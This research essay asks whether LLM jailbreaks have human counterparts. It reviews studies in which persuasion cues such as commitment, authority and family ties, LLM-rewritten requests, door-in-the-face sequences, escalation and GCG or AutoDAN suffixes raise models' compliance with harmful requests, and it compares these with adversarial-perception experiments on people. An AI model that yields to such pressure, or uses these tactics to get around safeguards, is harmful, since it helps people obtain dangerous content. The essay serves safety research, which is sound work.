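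For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. For example, a famous scientist asks the question in the authority prompt, and a stranger asks it in the control. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Another language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (correlation of about 0.73). Dolan reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026) that the human raters checked 70 conversations and that the headline rates include partial compliance.

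Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier answer | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% |
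| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of them. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total gain, and without it the average rise would be about 12 points instead of 16. The researchers warn against ranking the principles from these figures, because the effect depends heavily on how a prompt words a principle. It also depends on the model and the substance. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from a stranger to "your sister".

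The same group's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the seven principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%. The researchers think the gain was smaller in 2026 because the 2025 model was smaller and did not reason before answering, and because the request for an insult was easier to grant. Since the model and the requests both changed, the comparison can't show how much protection reasoning provides. Reasoning does seem to help a little, because the newer models sometimes noticed the tactic, as when one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up".

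### What a matched control adds

A good matched control removes only the cue, so it can show whether a jailbreak depends on it. In one prompt from *Call Me A Jerk*, the user says they asked other language models to call them names and 92% complied. The control is identical except that the figure is 8%. Compliance was 96% with the original prompt and 90% with the control, and only the number or chance can explain the difference. Repeated attempts and generous grading can raise both rates, but they should raise them by about the same amount.

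An experimenter can test whether a particular reason persuades a model by removing it from the prompt and keeping the rest. This isn't possible with a gibberish suffix, which contains no reason to comply. Researchers have deleted tokens from suffixes and put random strings in their place, but those controls can show only that one string works and another doesn't.

The controls in the main study vary in quality. In the commitment prompt, the model first answers an easier question about a related substance and then receives the real request, while the control contains only the real request. The persuasive version adds an extra turn and a page of relevant chemistry as well as a commitment. The model may be acting consistently with its earlier answer, or it may be continuing a conversation that already contains a similar answer. The control for social proof already presents the synthesis as a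 common topic in university courses, which may be why 57% of the control conversations ended in compliance.

The definition of a human counterpart also requires the effect to survive rewording, which a single pair of prompts can't show. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They wrote 400 short phrases, about 30 for each of 13 kinds of social influence, such as a claim to be the model's administrator or a plea from someone in a crisis. They then gave five open models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to summarise a topic only in bullet points and to summarise it in one paragraph without any.

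With no added phrase, the models usually tried to follow both instructions. When one of the phrases came before the second instruction, they shifted towards following that instruction alone. The shift was much larger than the length or position of the text could explain, and the researchers also used nonsense phrases as a baseline. The ranking of the 13 kinds of phrase was much the same on all five models. The experiment shows that social cues influence models across many wordings. None of the instructions was harmful, so the models had no reason to refuse, and the experiment did not test whether these cues defeat safety training.

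Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that, in simulated conversations, AI agents in lower-status roles were also more likely to follow harmful requests.

### Persuasion written by another model

An attacker can also use a language model to write persuasive prompts. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tests this with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. A model without safety training rewrote each request according to Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, and the original and rewritten requests were sent to six open models. Rewriting raised success rates on all six, for example from 19.4% to 71.7% on Vicuna and from 0.8% to 29.4% on Microsoft's Phi-4. GCG suffixes, tested on the same requests, reached 46.0% on Vicuna and 1.4% on Phi-4. The rewritten requests were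 also far harder to filter by perplexity, averaging about 24, compared with nearly 15,900 for the GCG prompts.

These gains are larger than those reported by Meincke and colleagues, but the comparison behind them is weaker. The attack counts as a success if any of seven rewrites works, while the original request gets one attempt. At Vicuna's rate of 19.4% per attempt, seven attempts at the unaltered requests would succeed at least once up to 78% of the time, so extra attempts alone could account for the whole rise to 71.7%. The same calculation gives only about 5% for Phi-4, so the rewriting must have had some effect there, as it must have for Llama-2 and Gemma. Even in those cases, the rewriting may have changed more than the pressure, because a model that recasts a request as a fight for a noble cause can easily make the request itself sound milder.

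The ranking of the principles by effectiveness also varied across models. Authority was the most effective on Gemma and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama-3. Geng and colleagues found a stable ranking across models, which suggests that some of the variation comes from mixing the social cue with other changes to the text, although they measured the effect on harmless instructions.

### A large request followed by a smaller one

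The seven principles do not cover every persuasion technique that works on people. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. Cialdini and colleagues described it in 1975. In their study, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked for it directly. In later reviews, the effect is reliable but usually small.

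Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine commercial models in August 2026. The larger request came first. For example, it told the model to rank every advertising agency by how complacent it was about its known problems, to call the ranking objectively correct and to say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The smaller request then asked for a single negative opinion, such as which agency was the most complacent, with the model's refusal still in the conversation. Jordan used 60 such questions, with ten conversations per question in each condition, and counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was.

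| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

The human effect appeared on four models, all made by Anthropic. It reversed on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. Different starting compliance rates can't explain this, because Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started at similar rates and moved in opposite directions.

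In another condition, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied more when the refused request was related, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points, so scaling back the same request seems to increase compliance. The original human experiments also found that the concession matters. Models differ in how they respond to having just refused something. An unrelated refusal made Opus 5 more compliant by 16.8 points and Haiku 4.5 less compliant by 30.5.

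In the other condition, the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic, which lowered compliance with the real question on all nine models. Jordan calculates that using this condition as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of them. The result also makes it less likely that an extra turn by itself raises compliance, which is relevant to the commitment prompt used by Meincke and colleagues, though the two experiments used very different requests.

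The technique is a poor jailbreak. Jordan also tried it on public benchmark requests that the models sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more often, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. The main experiment is also limited because all 60 questions follow one template and models helped write them.

Jordan's table includes the three models in the main study by Meincke and colleagues. All seven principles raised compliance on each of the three, but door-in-the-face produced no significant gain on any of them and a large loss on one. On GPT-5 mini, the commitment prompt raised the share of replies that weren't outright refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%, while door-in-the-face raised it by a statistically insignificant 5.2 points. A human experiment alone isn't enough to predict whether a technique will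 raise a given model's compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Pressure, or a familiar pattern in text

A model might respond to a cue without anything like pressure being involved. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn social patterns from books and conversations in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative replies. On this account, a request from a sister succeeds because a sister's question usually gets an answer in text, and the model continues that pattern without overriding anything.

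The wording of the prompts strengthens this objection. Several tell the model that it is a chemistry student and describe who walks up and asks the question, so the model has to write what the student would say. A novelist could write that line convincingly without being tempted to give the recipe away. Both versions of the prompt include the student, so the role alone can't explain the difference in compliance, but it may be what gives the sister or the famous scientist any influence. The prompts in *Call Me A Jerk* are less open to this objection because many address the model as itself. GPT-4o mini's compliance with the request for an insult rose from 32% to 72% when the user said that a well-known AI developer, rather than someone who knew nothing about AI, had promised the model's help.

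One of the scarcity prompts hardly resembles human pressure. It formats the request as data sent to software, with a field for the time until the system reboots, set to about 82 seconds. The control leaves out that field. A person who read it might recognise a deadline, but it isn't addressed to anyone, and missing it has no obvious consequence. The field might instead work by making the message look more like real traffic between programs, to which a program would reply with data. A fairer control would keep the field and set the reboot for next month. The 2025 version of the test was closer to this, since its prompts gave the model either 60 seconds or unlimited time to help.

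Models' responses differ from people's in places, as we would expect if models were only reproducing patterns from text. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication studies in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and it sometimes showed an effect where the original study had found none. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of a model that other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments.

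Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a survey of people makes a model more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs has no effect. Social proof is supposed to work through the behaviour of comparable others, which for a language model would be other language models. One would expect a system trained on human writing to prefer human opinion. But the finding doesn't fit easily with the insult experiment, where citing a higher compliance rate among other language models raised GPT-4o mini's own rate slightly, from 90% to 96%.

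The objection doesn't refute the override explanation as a claim about behaviour. People also learn to defer to authority, and Milgram described his volunteers as torn between two learned dispositions. If a model responds to the same cues as people and in the same direction, the attack counts as having a human counterpart, however the model acquired the habit. But the objection weakens the stronger claim that a model holds a norm and gives way under strain, because the compliance rates would look the same if it were imitating people who give way.

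Meincke and colleagues did not put equivalent requests to human chemists, so their study can't show whether people would share a dangerous recipe more readily with a sister than with a stranger, or how much more readily. The evidence that such cues lead people to break their norms has to come from other experiments, most of which tested much milder requests.

### Whether the weakness is "sociological, not technical"

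Meincke and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical". They argue that an attacker needs no special tools, only well-known persuasion tactics, and that a weakness shared by models from three companies can't be a quirk of one system.

The first argument is mostly right, since anyone can type a sentence about their sister. But Meincke and Shapiro's own account of the newer models complicates it. Dolan reports that they found compliance fell sharply when a model detected a tactic, which is why they buried the reboot time in a long list of dull data. Trying different wordings until one gets past the model is a search, even if people do it by hand and the result is readable, and it takes more skill than applying pressure.

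The second argument doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because adversarial images and gibberish suffixes can also work on systems they were not built for. Models trained on similar text with similar methods can share a technical quirk as easily as a habit of deferring to experts.

Gibberish suffixes defeat the same kind of safety training without any social content, so the conclusion can't hold for jailbreaks in general. It could still hold for the persuasion effect. Persuasion may well be the more practical attack on current commercial models. In tests by Li and colleagues, transferred suffixes had little or no effect on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the models on which persuasion worked, though the requests and grading were different.

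A developer has to deal with persuasion and gibberish suffixes separately. Training a model to resist flattery gives it no obvious protection against a string of broken code, and a filter that rejects improbable text will let through a polite question from a sister.

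## Experiments that look for adversarial inputs to people

The contrast between persuasion and gibberish suffixes depends on two assumptions, that persuasion works on people as well as models and that nothing like a suffix works on people. Experiments can test the second. Researchers have used the same kind of search that produces adversarial images to look for inputs that change what people see or choose without giving them a reason.

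The argument from gibberish doesn't strictly need the assumption that people have no comparable weakness. Even if some meaningless noise made people hand over their house keys, the noise wouldn't be a situational pressure, so an optimised suffix would still lack a situational counterpart. But explaining suffixes as adversarial examples, a quirk of trained networks, would be misleading if people had the same kind of weakness. The experiments so far concern perception, simple choices and the activity of neurons, not moral norms.

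### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Adversarial images often transfer from one network to another, so an image made to fool networks might also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage so that ten image networks would assign each one to the other class in its pair. They changed no pixel by more than 32 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. People can see a change of that size on a screen, but with time to look they still recognise what the photograph shows. To make transfer to people more likely, the researchers put a filter in front of each network to blur the picture away from its centre, as the eye does.

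Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. The viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people misidentify even some unaltered photographs, so a small influence can show up as a change in the error rate.

Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested copies with the same noise turned upside down, which keeps its amount and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Upside-down noise changed the answers of two networks not used in the search on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the aligned noise fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also did worse with the aligned noise. Their accuracy was lower than with upside-down noise in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes they saw.

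In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. A viewer might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, viewers picked the targeted answer more often than chance, so the noise pushed them towards a particular answer as well as making the picture harder to see. This effect was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

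The altered pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be more robust than the networks because the brain has many backward and sideways connections between its visual areas, which take time to act and which the networks lacked, or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to images that a search on this kind of network can't find.

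### Small changes with no time limit

Brief exposure is an artificial condition, and 32 levels is a large change for research on image networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including Elsayed, dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes. They also found that people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in pictures altered by up to 32 levels misclassified 13.5% of those with aligned noise and 8.9% of those with upside-down noise. Some of the effect that the earlier method found at that size may therefore come from noise covering a telling part of the animal.

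In three new experiments, each with about 390 participants, people viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. The maximum change was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The last column of the table shows how far the share of choices that matched the networks' predictions exceeded 50%.

| Photograph | The two versions | Bias (95% interval) |
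|---|---|---|
| A cat | Altered to look more like a cat, or less like one, to networks | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat", or with the same noise mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat", or towards a third class such as "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a possible flaw. In the first, noise might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose the version that looks more distorted, although a control experiment counted against this. In the third, the question can be close to nonsense, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. But the third design rules out the other two flaws, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named.

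The bias grew with the size of the change and was still detectable for a change of 2 levels. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at that size, while a network not used in the search did so 85.3% of the time. A 52% preference is too small to notice in one person's behaviour, since it would take about 2,500 choices to put it two standard errors above chance.

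The design also makes it unusually easy for the noise to affect people's choices. Both versions show the same omelette, so the photograph gives no reason to prefer either one, and even a faint influence can decide the choice. When participants had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. A jailbreak suffix must have a stronger effect, because it has to overturn the refusal that the harmful request strongly favours.

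Veerabadran and colleagues think the bias arises because people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Noise from two different kinds of network influenced people, so the effect doesn't depend on a single network design. In a direct comparison, people preferred the noise made with networks based on attention, which language models also use, even though attention wasn't modelled on the visual system. These networks rely a little more on shape, and their noise tended to follow the edges of objects.

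This qualifies the idea that adversarial images exploit features that people can't perceive. People may respond to some of the same features, but so weakly that the obvious content of the picture nearly always determines what they see. The researchers add that networks become harder to fool when they train on more images or on several tasks at once, so part of the gap between networks and people may be a difference of degree.

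### Guessing the machine's answer

Some adversarial images are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess the labels. In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Further experiments used altered handwritten digits, images that resembled television static, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Another simply asked participants to say what each pattern was. In each experiment, most participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

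Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. In two of the experiments, participants chose among all 48 labels for each pattern, and Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance. Guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count a person as agreeing. By the same method, about 45% of people choosing labels blindfolded would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people matched it on half of them.

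Both results are correct, but they address different questions. If people match the network five times as often as chance, that is good evidence that they can see some of what it responded to, even if they disagree with it nine times out of ten.

New experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that participants were making educated guesses from colour and curvature. A network had labelled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice among random alternatives, so the researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar shape. Across ten patterns, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing from a thousand labels.

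They also made their own static-like images, and people matched these to the network's labels no better than chance. In a final test, they used patterns that ten networks largely agreed on. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Strong transfer between networks therefore doesn't imply transfer to people.

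Even perfect guessing would mean little for the comparison with jailbreaks, because a person who guesses the label isn't fooled by the image. Zhou and Firestone also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The networks they tested had to choose a label from a list and could not make that distinction. Similarly, Rakotonirina and colleagues could partly see which tokens in their gibberish prompts mattered once they had the output beside them, but nobody would expect them to act on the prompts.

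### An adversary trained on human choices

A perceptual bias is some distance from an action. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer by searching for inputs that steer what people do. They worked in three stages:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next action.
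2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to control the first network by trial and error.
3. They used the adversary to run the task with new people.

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply make one better. Without steering, one would expect people to choose the two squares about equally often. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the square it was steering them toward 70% of the time.

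In simulations, the adversary did this by rewarding the target square early, until the player had settled on it, and then assigning the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square. An adversary adapted to a simple learning algorithm was much less effective against the network trained on human choices, which chose the target square about 58% of the time. Attacks on human choice therefore seem to transfer imperfectly between kinds of learner, as suffixes do between language models.

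The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the current participant's responses. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, the participant was an investor who received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner could return any share of the tripled amount. The adversary played the partner. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once it had gained the investor's trust, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid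 at random. Another version, trained to leave both players with similar totals, narrowed the gap.

A later competition also suggests that a quantitative model can improve the steering. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes how academic teams designed reward schedules to bias choices, using either such models or general psychological principles. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competitors, thousands of people took part and each made 100 decisions between two options. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that the model-based approach was the most effective.

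These are the strongest behavioural effects in this literature, but most of them don't involve a meaningless input. A smiling face is a reason to choose the same square again, and a generous repayment is a reason to trust a partner. In the trust game, the automated search found an old confidence trick, much as the TAP search against language models produced a fake order from an administrator. The reordered shapes are closer to a suffix, since their order gives nobody a reason to press the wrong key, but they caused about two extra errors in 350 trials. They also exploited a known weakness, because people in the original data made more of these errors later in the task and the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end.

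### Images that drive neurons, and light that causes seizures

Experimenters can also target brain activity directly, without looking at behaviour. Bashivan (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a neural network that models the visual system to design images that would produce chosen patterns of activity across groups of recording sites in V4, a region of the visual cortex. The method was imperfect, but it gave some independent control even over sites that respond to the same part of the visual field.

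Other experiments have run the search on a living brain. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the researchers picked one site in the visual cortex, and a program generated images guided by how strongly that site responded. This works like the GCG loop, with a firing rate in place of the probability of "Sure". A 2026 experiment on mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adds a control similar to the random strings used in suffix tests. Researchers synthesised images to excite a chosen neuron, along with randomly altered images that stayed closer to the neuron's preferred image. The random versions drew only about 55% as strong a response.

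Work on people has used a gentler version of the method. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a model, built from eight people's brain scans, that predicts how strongly a visual region will respond to an image. The researchers used it to pick the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000, and to synthesise new images for the same purpose. The responses they measured in people matched the targets well. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, another group generated images that target a model of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

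None of these experiments tried to change what a person does. Strong activity at one site in the visual cortex may not affect behaviour, because most of the brain's processing happens between that site and any decision. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a study by Yuan and colleagues that linked neurons to judgement. Yuan and colleagues modelled face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and used the model to alter images towards a target category. Both monkeys and people then classified the images as predicted, but the alterations were plainly visible, so a viewer could have guessed what answer the experimenter expected.

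In people with photosensitive epilepsy, light that flickers at certain rates can trigger a seizure. So a meaningless input can overwhelm the human nervous system, at least in a small minority of people, and they can't reason their way out of the response.

A seizure differs from a successful suffix in its outcome, because it stops a person from acting purposefully at all, while a model given the suffix writes a fluent answer to the request. A better parallel to a seizure would be the random change to Vicuna-13B's activations that made the model output only a blank line. A human equivalent of a suffix would have to leave a person fully capable and change one decision in a direction the attacker chose.

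### Why nobody can run GCG on a person

Failing to find such an input is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody can search for one properly. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidate inputs for a single request. A person who answered one every ten seconds would need about 89 eight-hour days. They would also remember earlier attempts, get bored and guess the purpose of the experiment, whereas a model starts each trial in the same state.

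GCG also uses the gradient, which nobody can compute through a brain. This is the smaller problem, since Hofer and colleagues got GCG to work about as well with random tokens in place of the gradient's shortlist. The lack of a score is more serious, because a model's probabilities show whether a swap brought the model slightly closer to complying even when it would still refuse, and a person's refusal doesn't show this. If a change to the input raised someone's chance of agreeing from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, an experimenter who saw only yes or no would need several hundred answers to notice, and GCG compares 512 changes at every step.

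The neuron experiments support this account, because a search on a living brain works when the target is a firing rate, which an instrument can read within moments as a graded number. Dezfouli and colleagues said the delays and the number of samples needed made it unfeasible to train their adversary directly on people, so they trained it on a network that imitated people. Elsayed and colleagues also had to use networks as stand-ins. All the behavioural results above therefore come from transfer attacks, and transfer is an unreliable test even for language models, since a model that resists suffixes built on other models may still be vulnerable to a search on its own internals.

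How little the failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the experiments were to succeed. Let $S$ be the claim that people have something like a suffix, and $N$ the fact that nobody has found one. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid N)}{P(\neg S \mid N)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)} \times \frac{P(N \mid S)}{P(N \mid \neg S)}$$

If no such input exists, nobody will find one, so $P(N \mid \neg S) = 1$. Suppose the experiments had a 5% chance of finding one if it did exist, so $P(N \mid S) = 0.95$. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such an input exists should then lower that estimate to about 49%. The 5% is invented, but the true figure is probably low, because nobody seems to have searched for an input that makes people break a norm.

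The long history of informal searching is only weak evidence that people have no equivalent of gibberish suffixes. Advertisers, hypnotists and con artists all have good reason to look for a phrase or sound that works without persuading, and what they have found mostly works through meaning. But people who wrote jailbreaks by hand also produced mostly readable ones, and nonsense suffixes appeared once programs could test hundreds of thousands of strings. Everyday exposure to noise is also weak evidence, since random strings hardly ever work on language models either.

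The search-asymmetry argument could explain why there is no evidence of an adversarial suffix that works on people, but it gives no reason to think one exists. Unlike copies of a model, people differ from one another, so even if a long search found a string that worked on one person, it might not work on anyone else.

### Noticing and reflecting

The second reply is that people can notice an odd input and stop to think. If someone asked a chemist for a dangerous recipe and ended with a line of broken code, the chemist would probably ask what the code meant, and would have no more reason to help than before. The image experiments give this some support, since pictures that misled people who saw them for a fraction of a second generally did not mislead people who had time to look.

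The support is partial, because in the later experiments, which used smaller changes, people could look for as long as they liked and still leaned slightly towards the networks' answer. Reflection can correct an influence only if the person notices it, and participants might well have taken the changes for ordinary flaws in the picture. Reflection also does not protect against a flicker that causes a seizure.

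Models can reflect too, and Qwen3.5-4B resisted suffixes better with its reasoning mode on, though far from completely. If people resist meaningless inputs largely because they reflect, then the difference between people and models is partly one of degree and may shrink as models reason more. Elsayed and colleagues' first explanation suggests something similar about vision, since it attributes people's resistance to processing that the study's feedforward networks lacked.

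Reflection is also a poor guarantee where the pressure has a meaning, as it was for Milgram's volunteers.

### The missing experiment on norms

No experiment seems to have used a meaningless input to make a person abandon a moral norm. The image studies measured which of two pictures people thought looked more like a cat, and Dezfouli and colleagues measured which square people chose, how often they pressed the wrong key and how much money they risked. None of these tasks required participants to do something they thought wrong, and the investors who lost money to a greedy partner broke no norm themselves.

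The closest proposal to a moral lapse comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who wondered whether someone could alter a photograph of a politician to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues still treated this as an open question in 2023, and pointed out that a weak effect on each viewer could matter across a large population. But judging a face is perception, and making a politician seem slightly less trustworthy is very different from getting a decent person to agree to do harm.

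Researchers could test for adversarial inputs without asking anyone to hurt another person. Dezfouli and colleagues say that their method can in principle apply to any decision-making task, so it could be tried on a game in which people privately roll a die and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can check an individual report, but an excess of high numbers across many players reveals lying. The adversary would control only features that have no bearing on honesty, such as screen colours or button order, and the experimenter would compare its choices with random ones. If lying rose by a couple of percentage points, that would be the first evidence, though weak, of a human counterpart to an adversarial suffix that affects whether people follow norms. If it did not, the result would be stronger evidence against such a counterpart than the current lack of examples, because researchers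 would have looked for one.

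## Sorting attacks between the two explanations, and counting them

Gibberish suffixes and matched persuasion prompts are unusually easy to sort, but most jailbreaks that people write are longer and messier. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and counted about six separate tactics per prompt. An experimenter needs a procedure for sorting individual attacks before counting how many fall under each explanation.

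### Four checks

Four checks cover the three parts of the working definition of a human counterpart:

1. Ask several readers what reason or pressure, if any, the prompt gives for complying.
2. Reword the attack, keeping the cue and changing as much else as possible.
3. Remove only the cue.
4. Look for experiments in which the same kind of cue led people to act against a norm they held.

If several readers independently name the same reason, the prompt contains a cue. If they find none, the attack has no human counterpart, and the other checks only help explain how it works. The reader check can mislead because people find meaning when asked to look for it, as Zhou and Firestone's participants did when they guessed a network's labels for meaningless patterns. The experimenter should therefore mix in random strings and accept "none" as an answer. Readers can also miss a reason hidden by a code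 or foreign language, so they should see a translation too.

An attack that survives rewording depends on something the versions share, not on a quirk of one exact string. The shared element need not be a cue, though. It could be the instruction to begin with "Absolutely!", for example. An attack that fails after rewording may have depended on its exact words, or the new version may have weakened the cue, so one rewrite isn't enough. The prompt sets in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) are a good model because they keep the goal fixed and vary only the framing. In one set, the goal is to stop people pirating the user's work. One version asks for this help as a consultant's advice on a film script, and another as a forum post for a documentary drama.

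Removing only the cue is harder. *Jailbroken* contains two good examples, both tested on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, the model answered 22% of the requests. Changing the phrase to "Hello!" cut this to 6%, close to the 3% it answered when given the requests alone. When forbidden to use the usual words of a refusal, the model answered 25%, and inverting those rules, so that it was told to consider apologising, cut this to zero. Neither change altered the prompt's length or layout much. The first difference is only seven answers against two, which could be chance, while the second is eight against none, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Both attacks depend on a particular instruction, but neither passes the reader check, because the instruction is no reason to comply.

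The removal check can also miss a cue that matters. If a prompt contains six tactics and any three are enough, removing any one changes nothing, so each tactic looks useless. The experimenter then has to remove tactics in groups, or start from the bare request and add them one at a time.

The check on people relies on experiments that may not exist. If nobody has run the relevant experiment, it remains an open question whether the attack has a human counterpart. A well-designed experiment in which people didn't yield would be evidence that it doesn't.

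### Six specimens

A GCG suffix fails the reader check, and most changes to its tokens destroy its effect, so it belongs with the adversarial examples. Some suffixes contain recognisable words, though, and the search may have kept a word such as "urgent" for its meaning. An experimenter could test this by replacing the word with a synonym, and then with an unrelated word that is equally rare. If only the synonym preserved the effect, the word's meaning would matter, although one meaningful word among gibberish is hardly a reason to comply.

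Readable optimised suffixes can fit either explanation. AutoDAN, an attack that *WildTeaming at Scale* compares with GCG, runs a genetic search that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people. Its prompts had a perplexity of 13 to 14 on the three models where both attacks ran, compared with 2,267 to 4,266 for GCG's. Readers will probably find excuses and orders in them, but people wrote those before the search began. Comparing the finished prompt with the one the search started from helps to classify the attack. If the original works as well, the attack is a human one that a program has polished. If only the altered version works, the program has found something that readers don't see, which is closer to an adversarial example.

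A claim of authority is the clearest case of an attack with a human counterpart. Readers can name the cue, a matched control isolated its effect on three current models, and Milgram's volunteers gave in to a stronger version of it in person. The main doubt is whether the attack still works when reworded, because the evidence that such cues work across many wordings comes only from harmless instructions.

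Attackers also start with a small request and move on to a larger one. Milgram's procedure escalated in the same way, with each switch only 15 volts above the last, although his 1963 study had no comparison group that began with a high voltage. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) had 48 students attack a small Italian chat model, and gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations. The removal check is the weak point because the earlier answer, like the commitment prompt that Meincke and colleagues used, also adds relevant material to the conversation. A better control would put the same material in a document that the user pastes in. If compliance stayed just as high, it would not matter that the model had written the material itself.

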